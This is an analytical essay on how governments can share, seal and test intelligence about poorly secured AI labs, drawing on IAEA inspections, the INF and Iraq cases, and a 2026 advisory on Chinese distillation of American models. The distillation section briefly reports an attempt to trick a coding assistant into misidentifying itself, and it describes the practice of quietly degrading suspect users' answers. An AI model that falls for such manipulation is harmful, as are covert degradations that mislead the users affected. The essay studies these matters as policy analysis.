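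Another option is to rebuild the finding from open sources. British commanders did something similar in the Second World War. When decoded messages gave them the position of an enemy convoy, they sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. An analyst who knows about the test server can look for job advertisements, court papers and published research that point the same way, so that anybody can check the finding.

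The open evidence will usually support a weaker conclusion. Suppose the weakness is 80% likely given the engineer's report, but only 55% likely on the open evidence alone. If the analyst publishes the 80% figure, an attentive lab can infer that the service has other evidence. The analyst should publish the lower figure, and a colleague who hasn't seen the secret report should check that figure, because someone who already knows the answer tends to overestimate how well the open evidence supports it.

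A private briefing lets the state show allies much more, but those allies are often not the governments it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson note that Washington might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia. The mismatch is worse for AI labs, because the government that could fix a Chinese lab's security is China's own. Allies also leak. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an E-International Relations interview, Carson said that President Trump's inadvertent disclosures, and the likelihood of leaks by unhappy officials, must have reduced confidence that the United States could keep secrets.

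Full publication convinces the most people, because anyone, including the lab's own staff, can test every detail. But it also ends the engineer's career, or worse, and alerts thieves to the server. It makes sense mainly after the engineer has left safely and the lab has repaired the fault. By then it can show that the intelligence service was right, but it does little to help anyone decide whether to trust the lab today.

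A state can take a middle course between private briefing and full publication by giving its evidence to an international body that keeps the details secret and announces its own conclusion.

### What the nuclear inspectors gained by keeping secrets

Carnegie and Carson describe the body's work in three steps:

1. It receives the evidence and stores it securely, letting only a few named staff see it.
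2. Its experts compare the evidence with other sources, and reject it if it is wrong.
3. It publishes its conclusion and any further evidence it has gathered itself, without the secret details.

Sharing intelligence through a separate body works only if states believe the body is neutral and can keep secrets. It doesn't have to be leak-proof, but it has to limit the damage from leaks enough that a state still gains more than it loses by exposing a rival.

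The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is one of their examples of success. American officials resisted giving it intelligence until the prosecutor's office adopted rules to protect confidential information. Washington then supplied important evidence, which helped the prosecutor indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

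Their most relevant case for AI labs is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't secretly making bombs. Until 1991 its inspectors looked only at sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War they discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and the agency began to rely on other evidence as well. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank, a file on a country may contain the government's declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite images, data on nuclear trade and smuggling, and intelligence from other states. The agency compares the declarations with the other evidence.

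*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it with the agency, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The study used new data on the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA, together with all known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons.

The finding about sharing directly supports their theory, but the one about facilities is harder to interpret. The end of the Cold War, which they think made the reforms possible, also left the United States as the only superpower and made it easier to build coalitions against states seeking a bomb. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers in the same decade. Any of these changes could have discouraged governments from building secret plants. A count of suspected facilities also misses the ones nobody suspects, so it would fall if governments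 got better at hiding them.

James Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains why intelligence agencies and inspectors need each other. The agencies are flexible and better at finding the first signs of cheating. Inspectors are widely accepted as legitimate, so they can visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. The agencies have to share what they know before inspectors can follow it up. Acton concedes that this sharing is controversial and risky for both, but thinks it is essential to checking compliance with arms treaties and should become more common.

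A later episode in Iran shows how intelligence and inspection can work together. In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that is strongly critical of Iran, argued that the archive contained information inspectors could act on. IAEA inspectors did so, visiting several undeclared places in 2019 and 2020 and finding traces of processed uranium. Anyone who distrusted the Israeli documents could then consider the inspectors' samples instead.

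A state that has been refused access to an AI lab cannot send inspectors. If it shared its evidence with another body, that body could compare it with other governments' evidence, but could not check it further unless the lab agreed to answer questions.

### When keeping quiet protects the rule

A trusted body would make it easier to expose violations, but Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule in two ways. States that learn others are breaking the rule may conclude that breaking it carries little shame. They may also feel threatened by a particular violation and copy it in self-defence.

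One model treats this as a game between three states. The first may break a rule, the second may follow its example, and only the third, the enforcer, knows what the first has done. In the model, the enforcer does best to keep quiet if exposure wouldn't stop the offender and would push the second state to copy it, and to publish otherwise.

They then looked at 13 cases of countries pursuing nuclear weapons after governments had negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, counting Iraq before and after 1990 as two. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990), American officials expected the programme to continue and feared that other countries would follow, and they hid what they knew. In the other eight, officials lacked at least one of those beliefs, and they shared what they knew. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of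 Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

The pattern fits the theory in all 13 cases, though other reasons could explain American silence about Pakistan. The documents show what American officials feared, but not that other countries would have built bombs.

Their other work also cites Pakistan, as a case in which Washington withheld evidence to protect its sources. If Washington had also feared that disclosure would set off a chain reaction, a secure channel to the IAEA might not have persuaded it to share anything, because a body that keeps secrets well can only protect sources.

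For AI labs, the model favours telling a lab about a fault that it can repair quickly, such as the alarm on the test server. The benefit of announcing that a lab couldn't withstand a top state service is less clear. No lab could fix that soon, and if every company's rating is known to be poor, directors may see less reason to pay for better security than their competitors have. Anthropic has already said publicly that no leading developer is secure against the most capable states, so a poor rating may reveal little that isn't already known.

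Governments that suspect an enforcer of hiding violations will trust the rule less. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it discloses, such as an international organisation, might help. It would still depend on states for evidence, and Carnegie and Carson expect states to hand over evidence against their rivals and keep back evidence against themselves and their friends. A body monitoring AI labs would receive evidence about Chinese labs from the United States and about American labs from China, and might receive very little about a French lab.

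### Iran and the documents it could not keep

The government under investigation sees the trusted body differently. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA files that they said had come from a laptop in Iran. The files described converting uranium into a form used for enrichment, testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of a missile, apparently to carry a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called this work the "alleged studies". Under a work plan agreed in August 2007, the agency promised to give Iran access to the documents it had.

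By May 2008 the agency could keep that promise only in part. It had received much of the material in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it had not authorised the inspectors to give Iran copies. The inspectors had seen some documents without being allowed to keep them, so they couldn't pass those on. Iran was expected to explain the documents it was shown, though its experts could not take them away.

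Iran replied in 117 pages that the documents were forgeries. It said that anyone could fabricate electronic files, and that these lacked the stamps that genuine secret Iranian documents would carry. It didn't dispute that some of the people, organisations and activities in them were real, but said the work was for civilian or conventional military purposes.

An outsider couldn't tell much from this reply, because a skilled forger would mix real names with invented work, and a guilty government would admit the parts it could explain. Without complete copies, Iran also found it harder to defend itself, whether or not it was guilty. Complete copies might have let it show that a letterhead was wrong or that an official was abroad on the day he supposedly signed a letter. But those details would also have helped Iran work out who had passed on the files, and that person might have been killed,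 so the disclosure was possible only because the details were kept secret.

The IAEA repeatedly asked the suppliers to let it share more, and reported in 2009 that their restrictions were making its discussions with Iran more difficult. In November 2011 it judged the information credible overall, by then citing material from more than ten member states as well as its own work. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. The allegations were broadly right, although that doesn't prove every file was genuine.

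Iranian officials also argued that the inspectors had never formally found "non-compliance". *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* calls this argument wrong, but accepts that the agency's governing board had created confusion in how it responded to breaches by South Korea and Egypt, which had effectively been non-compliance too. An accused state has some reason to doubt the process when friendlier countries avoid the label.

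#### Leaks in both directions

Iran also complained that the IAEA couldn't protect Iran's secrets. In November 2012 AP published a graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Two American-based physicists soon showed that the graph's two curves were inconsistent by a factor of about a million, an error that either a forger or an Iranian scientist could have made. AP said officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked the graph, and Mark Hibbs's *Intel Inside* (2012) reported speculation in Vienna that they wanted to prevent a negotiated solution. The agency's director, Yukiya Amano, refused to confirm or deny that the agency knew of the document. *Intel Inside* also said that specialists had spent a decade changing how the agency inspects countries without explaining the changes to its member states.

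In 2015 AP obtained a confidential arrangement for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check Parchin, an Iranian military site. According to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*, Iranian experts would collect the samples with Iranian equipment. Iran protested the leak, and Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said that reports misrepresented the arrangement. An American senator threatened to cut funding unless Washington could see the agency's agreements with Iran. The IAEA was under pressure both to keep its agreements confidential and to disclose them.

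The most serious accusation came in June 2025, when Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, published documents that it said showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. The next day Israel attacked Iran and killed several more scientists. Klarenberg (2025), writing for a partisan outlet, repeated the claim as fact, but nobody has independently verified it. Some of the names were already public. A 2007 Security Council resolution had listed Fereydoon Abbasi, whom Israel killed in the attack.

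Iran's parliament nevertheless voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country. The accusation was one of several reasons. Iran was also angry that the agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. A false accusation of leaking can do nearly as much damage as a true one if the inspected state already believes that the body works for its enemies. An American or Chinese AI lab would probably have the same worry if asked to hand over the names of staff with access to its weights.

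### Sealing the evidence now and opening it later

An assessing state that can't show its evidence today can use a hash function to prove later that it had the evidence. A hash function is a public method that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

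The state would proceed as follows:

1. It adds a long random number to the file. Without this, a rival could guess the contents, compute the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match.
2. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it on a known date, for example in several countries' newspapers.
3. Once the source is safe, perhaps years later, it releases the file and the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

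A match proves that the file existed when the fingerprint was published and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true or even that it came from the lab. Publishing a fingerprint of the laptop files in 2005 would have defeated any claim that the Americans altered them afterwards, but not Iran's actual claim that they were forged from the start.

Sealed evidence is more convincing if it contains something that only later becomes public. Suppose that in January a state deposits a sealed file in which it claims that a lab switched off a particular alarm the previous autumn. In June thieves rob the lab, and the lab then publishes its own investigation, which describes the same alarm. When the state opens the file, readers can see that it had accurate information about the lab's internal security. They will also see that it knew about the weakness five months before the theft and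 may have kept quiet, which gives a government a good reason to leave such a file sealed.

A state could also cheat by depositing ten sealed estimates that each name a different lab as the weakest, waiting for a theft, and opening only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, states would have to say in advance how many estimates they had deposited and open all of them by a fixed date, but an intelligence service with a source still in place can't do that without risking the source.

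A state can make it easier to release part of a file later by fingerprinting each page separately and then fingerprinting the list of page fingerprints. If it released three pages of a 50-page file along with the list, readers could confirm that those pages belonged to the original. They would know that 47 pages were missing, but not whether the missing pages contradicted the three released.

Stolen emails sometimes carry better proof. Many mail servers add a digital signature to outgoing messages so that spam filters can recognise forgeries. Anyone with the server's public key can confirm that a signed message left that server unaltered, however it was obtained. Researchers used these signatures to authenticate some of the emails that WikiLeaks published in 2016 from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. A signed email from a lab's security manager would show that he had written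 about the alarm, but not that he was right, and the exact text would help the lab find the leak.

### A body for AI labs

No existing organisation could readily take on the IAEA's role. The IAEA's own expertise is in nuclear engineering. The network of government AI safety institutes that began work in 2024 has American and British members but no Chinese one. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, but Washington would be unlikely to trust it with secrets about Chinese labs. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose members handle hacking incidents around the world, has American and Chinese members. But it suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, so a Chinese lab might doubt its neutrality.

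An international body could instead gather its own intelligence. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009), the Washington Institute, a think tank, proposed a full intelligence office for the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson explain that states rarely agree to such arrangements because governments regard intelligence as central to their sovereignty and fear that the new office would one day spy on them. The United States and China would both fear an organisation that could hack their AI labs.

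A new body would more plausibly be small and receive evidence from states. Its first difficulty would be keeping that evidence secure. A staff member at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, which was tolerable because the systems still kept everyone else out. For an AI body, the states able to get in would include the two whose secrets it held. In 2018 Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers in The Hague trying to break into the wireless network of the international body that polices chemical weapons.

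The body should therefore keep as little evidence as possible. An official could bring the evidence to a room without network connections, let two or three experts read it and question him, and then take it away. The experts would keep only their conclusion and a digital fingerprint of the file, so they could tell if anyone later swapped in a different one. Washington and Beijing might choose equal numbers of experts, with a chair acceptable to both. Like Hans Blix's inspectors in Iraq, the experts would not be allowed to pass intelligence back to the governments that supplied it.

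The accused lab would need some way to answer. In cases involving secret evidence, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue against it on the accused person's behalf. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, which is a serious handicap. An advocate for a lab could still put general questions to the lab before reading the file, and then ask whether three reports came from one informant or whether the intelligence service had tested other explanations.

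The lab might have secrets of its own to protect. South Korea once refused to provide shipbuilding costs in a trade dispute with the European Union, saying the figures would help its firms' competitors. As Carnegie and Carson note, the Europeans couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting real business secrets or hiding a violation. A lab that refused to show its access logs would leave the body in the same position. The body could ask to see a narrow part of the logs in the same closed room, and say in its conclusion if the lab declined.

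Publishing a finding that a lab's security is weak would attract thieves, so the body should first tell the lab's government and allow a fixed period for repairs. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. After the repair period, the body could announce that it had found a weakness and whether the lab had fixed it, without describing the weakness.

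None of this would make Washington and Beijing trust the body at first. They could test it at little risk with evidence about their own labs. Each government would submit a dozen findings, some true and some invented, and see whether the experts could tell them apart and whether any detail turned up in the newspapers or in the other side's behaviour. If the body did poorly, either government could withdraw before it had risked a real source. Doing well would be only limited evidence that the body could be trusted, because each government would probably submit nothing whose loss mattered, and a spy in the body might wait for something better.

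## Using the judgement when the other state denies it

A government that tells a rival that one of the rival's AI labs is poorly secured should expect a denial. The lab has customers to reassure, its government won't want foreigners judging its companies, and both may be unaware of the weakness. The assessing state then has to decide how far to press the claim, and each further step brings in more people who will want to see evidence.

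### The steps of a dispute

| Step | Who has to believe the evidence | What the assessing state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | Nobody yet | One fact the lab can check, such as the address of an exposed server |
| Formal consultation | The rival's officials | A promise the lab may have broken, and enough detail for a specific reply |
| Demand for an inspection | Whoever votes on it | A place to look, and something that will still be there when the inspectors arrive |
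| Public accusation | Allies, journalists, the lab's customers | Evidence that strangers can test, or a record that makes them trust the accuser |
| Countermeasures | The state's own officials, and any ally that has to join in | Evidence strong enough to justify the cost of being wrong |

When the estimate is weak, only a private question can work. An ambassador can ask whether a particular server is supposed to be open to the internet without accusing anyone. The lab can then check the server, fix it and have its government reply that there was never a problem. The assessing state may not learn whether it was right, but the server will have been fixed.

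Consultation and inspection depend on an agreement like the ones the United States and the Soviet Union had after 1972. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement about how their labs guard model weights, so a dispute over lab security would currently go straight from a private question to a public accusation, or to countermeasures with no public accusation.

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may take in response to a rival's illegal act. If the rival did nothing illegal, a state that takes one has itself broken the law. Running a careless lab probably breaks no rule of international law, so the legally safe responses are unfriendly but lawful, such as restricting exports or telling domestic companies not to use the lab's products.

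### Evidence that no judge would accept

A judge asks whether the accuser has proved the charge. A government also has to ask what it would lose by being wrong in either direction. Suppose that responding to a true report would save the state 10 units of harm. (The numbers are invented.) The state should respond if

probability × 10 > (1 − probability) × cost of responding to a false report

If acting on a true report does 10 units of good, and asking privately about a false one might do 1 unit of harm, then asking is worthwhile when the report is more than about 9% likely to be true. A false public accusation might do 10 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. If broad sanctions over a false report would do 30 units of harm because the rival would retaliate, the threshold is 75%.

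A state that estimates a 30% chance that criminals have stolen a model should therefore ask the rival about it without accusing anyone. No court would rule against a lab on a 30% chance, however many hospitals were at risk, but the state can still tell its own hospitals and banks to prepare for an attack, which costs little and requires no proof.

This reasoning can justify almost any response if officials assume a large enough harm. If sanctions do 30 units of harm but prevent 1,000 when the report is true, they pass the test at a probability of 3%. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 for responding to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A government that reasons this way has to give the same weight to unlikely but severe harms that acting could cause.

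The International Court of Justice showed in 1949 what evidence a neutral judge would want. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The court rejected this because so serious a charge required more certainty. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania had watched the channel closely and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The judges added that a state's control of its territory doesn't by itself prove that it knew what happened there.

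Britain had collected some of its evidence by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. The court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still used the evidence. Britain also withheld naval orders as secret, and the court did not hold this against it. A state with evidence from a break-in might find this somewhat encouraging, but neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so a dispute over a lab is unlikely to reach it.

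### The Russian missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked compliance until 2001, when their mandate expired. After that each side relied on its own intelligence.

By American accounts, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. American diplomats raised the tests with Russia privately in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it didn't name the missile or describe the tests. Russia denied the charge, asked for evidence, and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

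The United States had given Russia more detail than it gave the public, including, according to the State Department, the names of the companies that made the missile and the coordinates of the tests. The treaty's consultative body met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, but settled nothing. Further details might have persuaded other countries, but could also have shown Russia which satellite or informant had revealed the tests.

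In November 2017 a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then stopped denying that the missile existed and argued instead that its range was under 500 kilometres. This was some progress, because the two governments were finally arguing about the same missile.

A year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the Americans thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal to anyone who did not know that both used the same missile.

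Coats's explanation was more useful than the missile's name because other governments could compare it with what they knew. The Netherlands had said days earlier that it could confirm the missile from its own sources. NATO's wording also hardened, from calling a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment" in July 2018 to declaring in December that the allies had concluded there was one. The allies had political reasons to support Washington, but several had been cautious for years.

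In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow, and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American and allied diplomats stayed away. The display couldn't have shown how far the missile flew, and a state that wants its denial believed has to offer a test that could prove the denial false.

The United States left the treaty that August. It had convinced its allies, but Russia kept the missiles in place, and the treaty banning them had ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country, and Reuters reported a Ukrainian official's claim that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, the American accusation was right, and outsiders got their best evidence for it eleven years later.

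### The case against Iraq

In September 2002, American senators asked for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons before voting on war. The intelligence agencies produced one in less than three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme, and the Department of Energy's experts disputed that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium.

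The public saw a shorter paper, released on 4 October. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the paper left out many of the estimate's qualifications, including phrases such as "we judge", and that this made opinions read like facts. Congress voted to authorise force the following week.

The claim about biological weapons laboratories on trucks came mainly from the Iraqi engineer already mentioned, a refugee in Germany codenamed Curveball. American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from him. The day before Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council, an American who had met Curveball emailed his doubts about Curveball. A CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

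On 5 February 2003, Powell showed the council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and cited four sources for the trucks. Military intelligence had already warned that one of the other three was a fabricator, but nobody connected the warning with the speech. "These are not assertions," Powell told the council. He had spent days at the CIA removing claims he thought weak, so he probably believed the rest.

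The presentation persuaded people who already trusted Washington. Many Americans found it convincing, and ten central and eastern European governments issued a statement of support the same day. France, Russia and China still wanted more time for inspections. Germany, whose intelligence service had supplied Curveball's story, opposed the war. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain stopped seeking a second resolution, and the invasion began within days.

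Publishing the claims did make them testable, because UN inspectors were in Iraq. Hans Blix, who led them, told the council on 14 February that activity Powell had shown at one munitions site could have been routine. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, said that the tubes were unlikely to be for enrichment and that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were not authentic. Powell had left the uranium claim out, but President Bush had made a similar one in January.

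Within about a month, inspectors had weakened several parts of the American case. The war went ahead because Washington had decided to act before the checks were finished. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a presidential commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraq's weapons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

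Iraq's denials counted for very little, partly because it had lied to inspectors in the 1990s. An AI lab's denials may be dismissed in the same way, with less justification. A lab that has lost its weights and one that hasn't will both say that their models are secure, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from the denial and would be wrong to treat it as evidence of a cover-up.

### Six Chinese companies and an American advisory

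The nearest AI example concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, rather than poor security. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable also told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and TechRadar reports that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington called the White House accusation "pure slander".

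On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

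The accusation combines three claims that need different evidence. The American developers' own records could support the first, that people working for these companies sent millions of requests to American models. The agencies say, for example, that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product, a detail that probably came from somebody who had read the requests.

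The claim that the answers trained particular Chinese models is harder to support. The agencies state that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic's records could show who asked the questions but not how the answers were used. Analysts may have inferred the training from the timing and from similarities between the models, or the agencies may have information from inside Moonshot, and Moonshot will presumably want to find out which.

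The claim about the Chinese government has the least visible support. "Likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80% on the American intelligence scale, but the sentences making the claim include no confidence level or reasons. Beijing could have known because it directed the copying, because it watches its AI companies closely, or because American newspapers had been writing about distillation since early 2025, and the judges in the Corfu Channel case would have wanted to know which.

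When an accuser withholds the evidence, readers can judge the accusation only by the details they can check, so those details need to be right. One list in the advisory looks wrong. It names the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, which DeepSeek issued under similar names, and got the dates wrong. The error, if it is one, doesn't show that the copying never happened.

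#### What the House committees added

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese AI models in the American economy. Over seven months they had collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, and received classified briefings. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The contents page lists two public annexes and a classified one.

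Members of Congress with access to a classified annex can compare the public claims with the secret evidence, which is a real check if some of them are sceptical. Everyone else knows only that the annex exists, so a reader in Beijing or Paris can't tell whether it supports the finding on distillation or some other part of the report.

The committees also relied on the September advisory, so their report is not independent confirmation of it. Their language was also firmer. The agencies had said that Beijing likely knew, while the chairmen wrote in their foreword that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The classified briefings may have justified the change, but outsiders cannot judge that. The summary of the Iraq estimate lost its qualifications in much the same way.

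#### What it implies about American labs

Both documents provide some evidence about the security of American labs, though neither grades the security of Chinese ones. If the agencies are right, six companies used American models against the developers' rules for well over a year, through resold accounts and middlemen who disguised where requests came from. The developers evidently had trouble working out who their customers were. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably consider this when judging American labs, although asking a model questions is very different from gaining access to its weights.

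The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts and subtly worsen the answers they get, a countermeasure that needs very little proof. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, which include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Companies can also move a suspect to a weaker model without telling them. An honest start-up that runs automated jobs overnight might show the same signs, pay for the best model and never learn why its results had got worse. Because the mistake harms a stranger, the company and the government can easily ignore it.

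Washington also has reasons to act regardless of who knew what. Just Security published an argument that the American government has its own security interest in keeping extracted capabilities from the Chinese military. On that view, a company's guilt matters less than where the capability ends up. By the same reasoning, Beijing could restrict an American developer because its models might be stolen, without showing that anyone had stolen one.

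### Demanding an inspection

An agreement could give a denied accusation somewhere to go. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a procedure for challenge inspections, which a state demands on suspicion at a place the accused state did not choose:

1. A member asks the treaty's agency to inspect a suspected site, or the agency's own analysts raise a concern.
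2. An executive council considers the information, and may ask for more.
3. A majority of the council has to approve the inspection.
4. The accused state must give access within 24 hours. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. The inspectors come from the agency, and both the accused and the accuser must have approved them.

Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changed the limit.

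The council in MIRI's draft begins with two members, the United States and China. A majority of two is two, so if both may vote, the accused state can block any inspection by voting no. The voting rule in Article X makes no exception for the state under suspicion. China could refuse an inspection in Hangzhou and the United States one in San Francisco, which would leave them roughly where they are now.

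Barring the accused state from voting would create the opposite problem, because the accuser would be the only voter left and could order 20 inspections a year on whatever evidence it liked. A third member could cast the deciding vote, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a country that neither expected to side with the other. With a dozen or more members, one vote would rarely decide the outcome.

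Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. No state is known to have demanded such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because governments fear retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. A rule that makes inspections hard to block therefore doesn't guarantee that states will request them.

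The accused state could also block an inspection through the choice of inspectors. MIRI's agency would keep lists of approved people, which helps if both states agree to the lists before any dispute. But a state could stall an inspection that the council had voted for by approving nobody, or by withdrawing its approval on the day. To prevent this, the agency would need to require a minimum number of names and forbid states from removing any of them once a request had arrived.

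MIRI designed the procedure to find hidden chips and forbidden training, and 24 hours' notice leaves little time to empty a data centre. But it gives a lab enough time to hide many security problems. Staff can put a password on an open server in a minute, delete an embarrassing log and move stray copies of the weights over the network, which officials searching cars at the gate would miss. Inspectors might still learn useful things from the age of the alarm system or from employees who don't know the official story. The draft would also need to cover lab security, because the grounds for an inspection are "dangerous AI activities", and a badly guarded server may not be one.

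### The incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a place to ask each other private questions. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

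The two countries have made slow progress since then. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese side reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without explaining them, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) said the trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking.

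Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, led by the officials who run their trade talks.

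Whether the channel helps with lab security depends on how the text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would cover a stolen model and who would sit at each end. If a stolen model counts, an American official who learned that criminals had robbed a lab in Hangzhou would know whom to call. The official would still have no obvious reason to use the channel to warn that a lab looked easy to rob, though a warning before any theft would be more useful.

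The two governments could widen the definition to include weaknesses that might soon lead to an incident. They would also need to agree that a warning is not an accusation and that the recipient doesn't have to reply. Whoever receives a warning has to be able to reach a private company's security team at night, which a trade official may not be able to do. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for building a habit of talking early. A few routine test messages would show whether the line works before anyone has to trust a warning sent over it.

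The September accusation evidently didn't prevent the agreement on the channel, which came less than three weeks later. Washington also tightened its restrictions on chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Both governments seem able to accuse and retaliate in public while they talk in private, at least when the accusation is about copying.

### False accusation and silence

A state that speaks up only when it is fairly sure will still make false accusations. If it publicly accuses ten labs, each on a well-calibrated 70% judgement, on average three of the accusations will be wrong. The wrongly accused companies may lose customers, and their government will cite their cases whenever it faces another accusation. The seven correct accusations will also do damage, because thieves will learn from them which labs have weak security.

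Other countries remember intelligence errors for a long time. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and published far more of its intelligence than usual. The warning was correct, but several European governments had doubted it, partly because American intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. An American claim about a Chinese lab would meet the same doubts, and Washington would be at least as doubtful of a Chinese claim about an American lab.

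Staying silent also does harm, which is harder to see because no commission reports on a warning that a government didn't send. By Washington's dates, Russia had been testing its missile for about five years before American diplomats raised it, and it went on to deploy the missile anyway. Earlier complaints might not have prevented the deployment, but they would have come before Russia had finished the work. A government has even less time to respond to the theft of a model, because the thief can make more copies on the first day.

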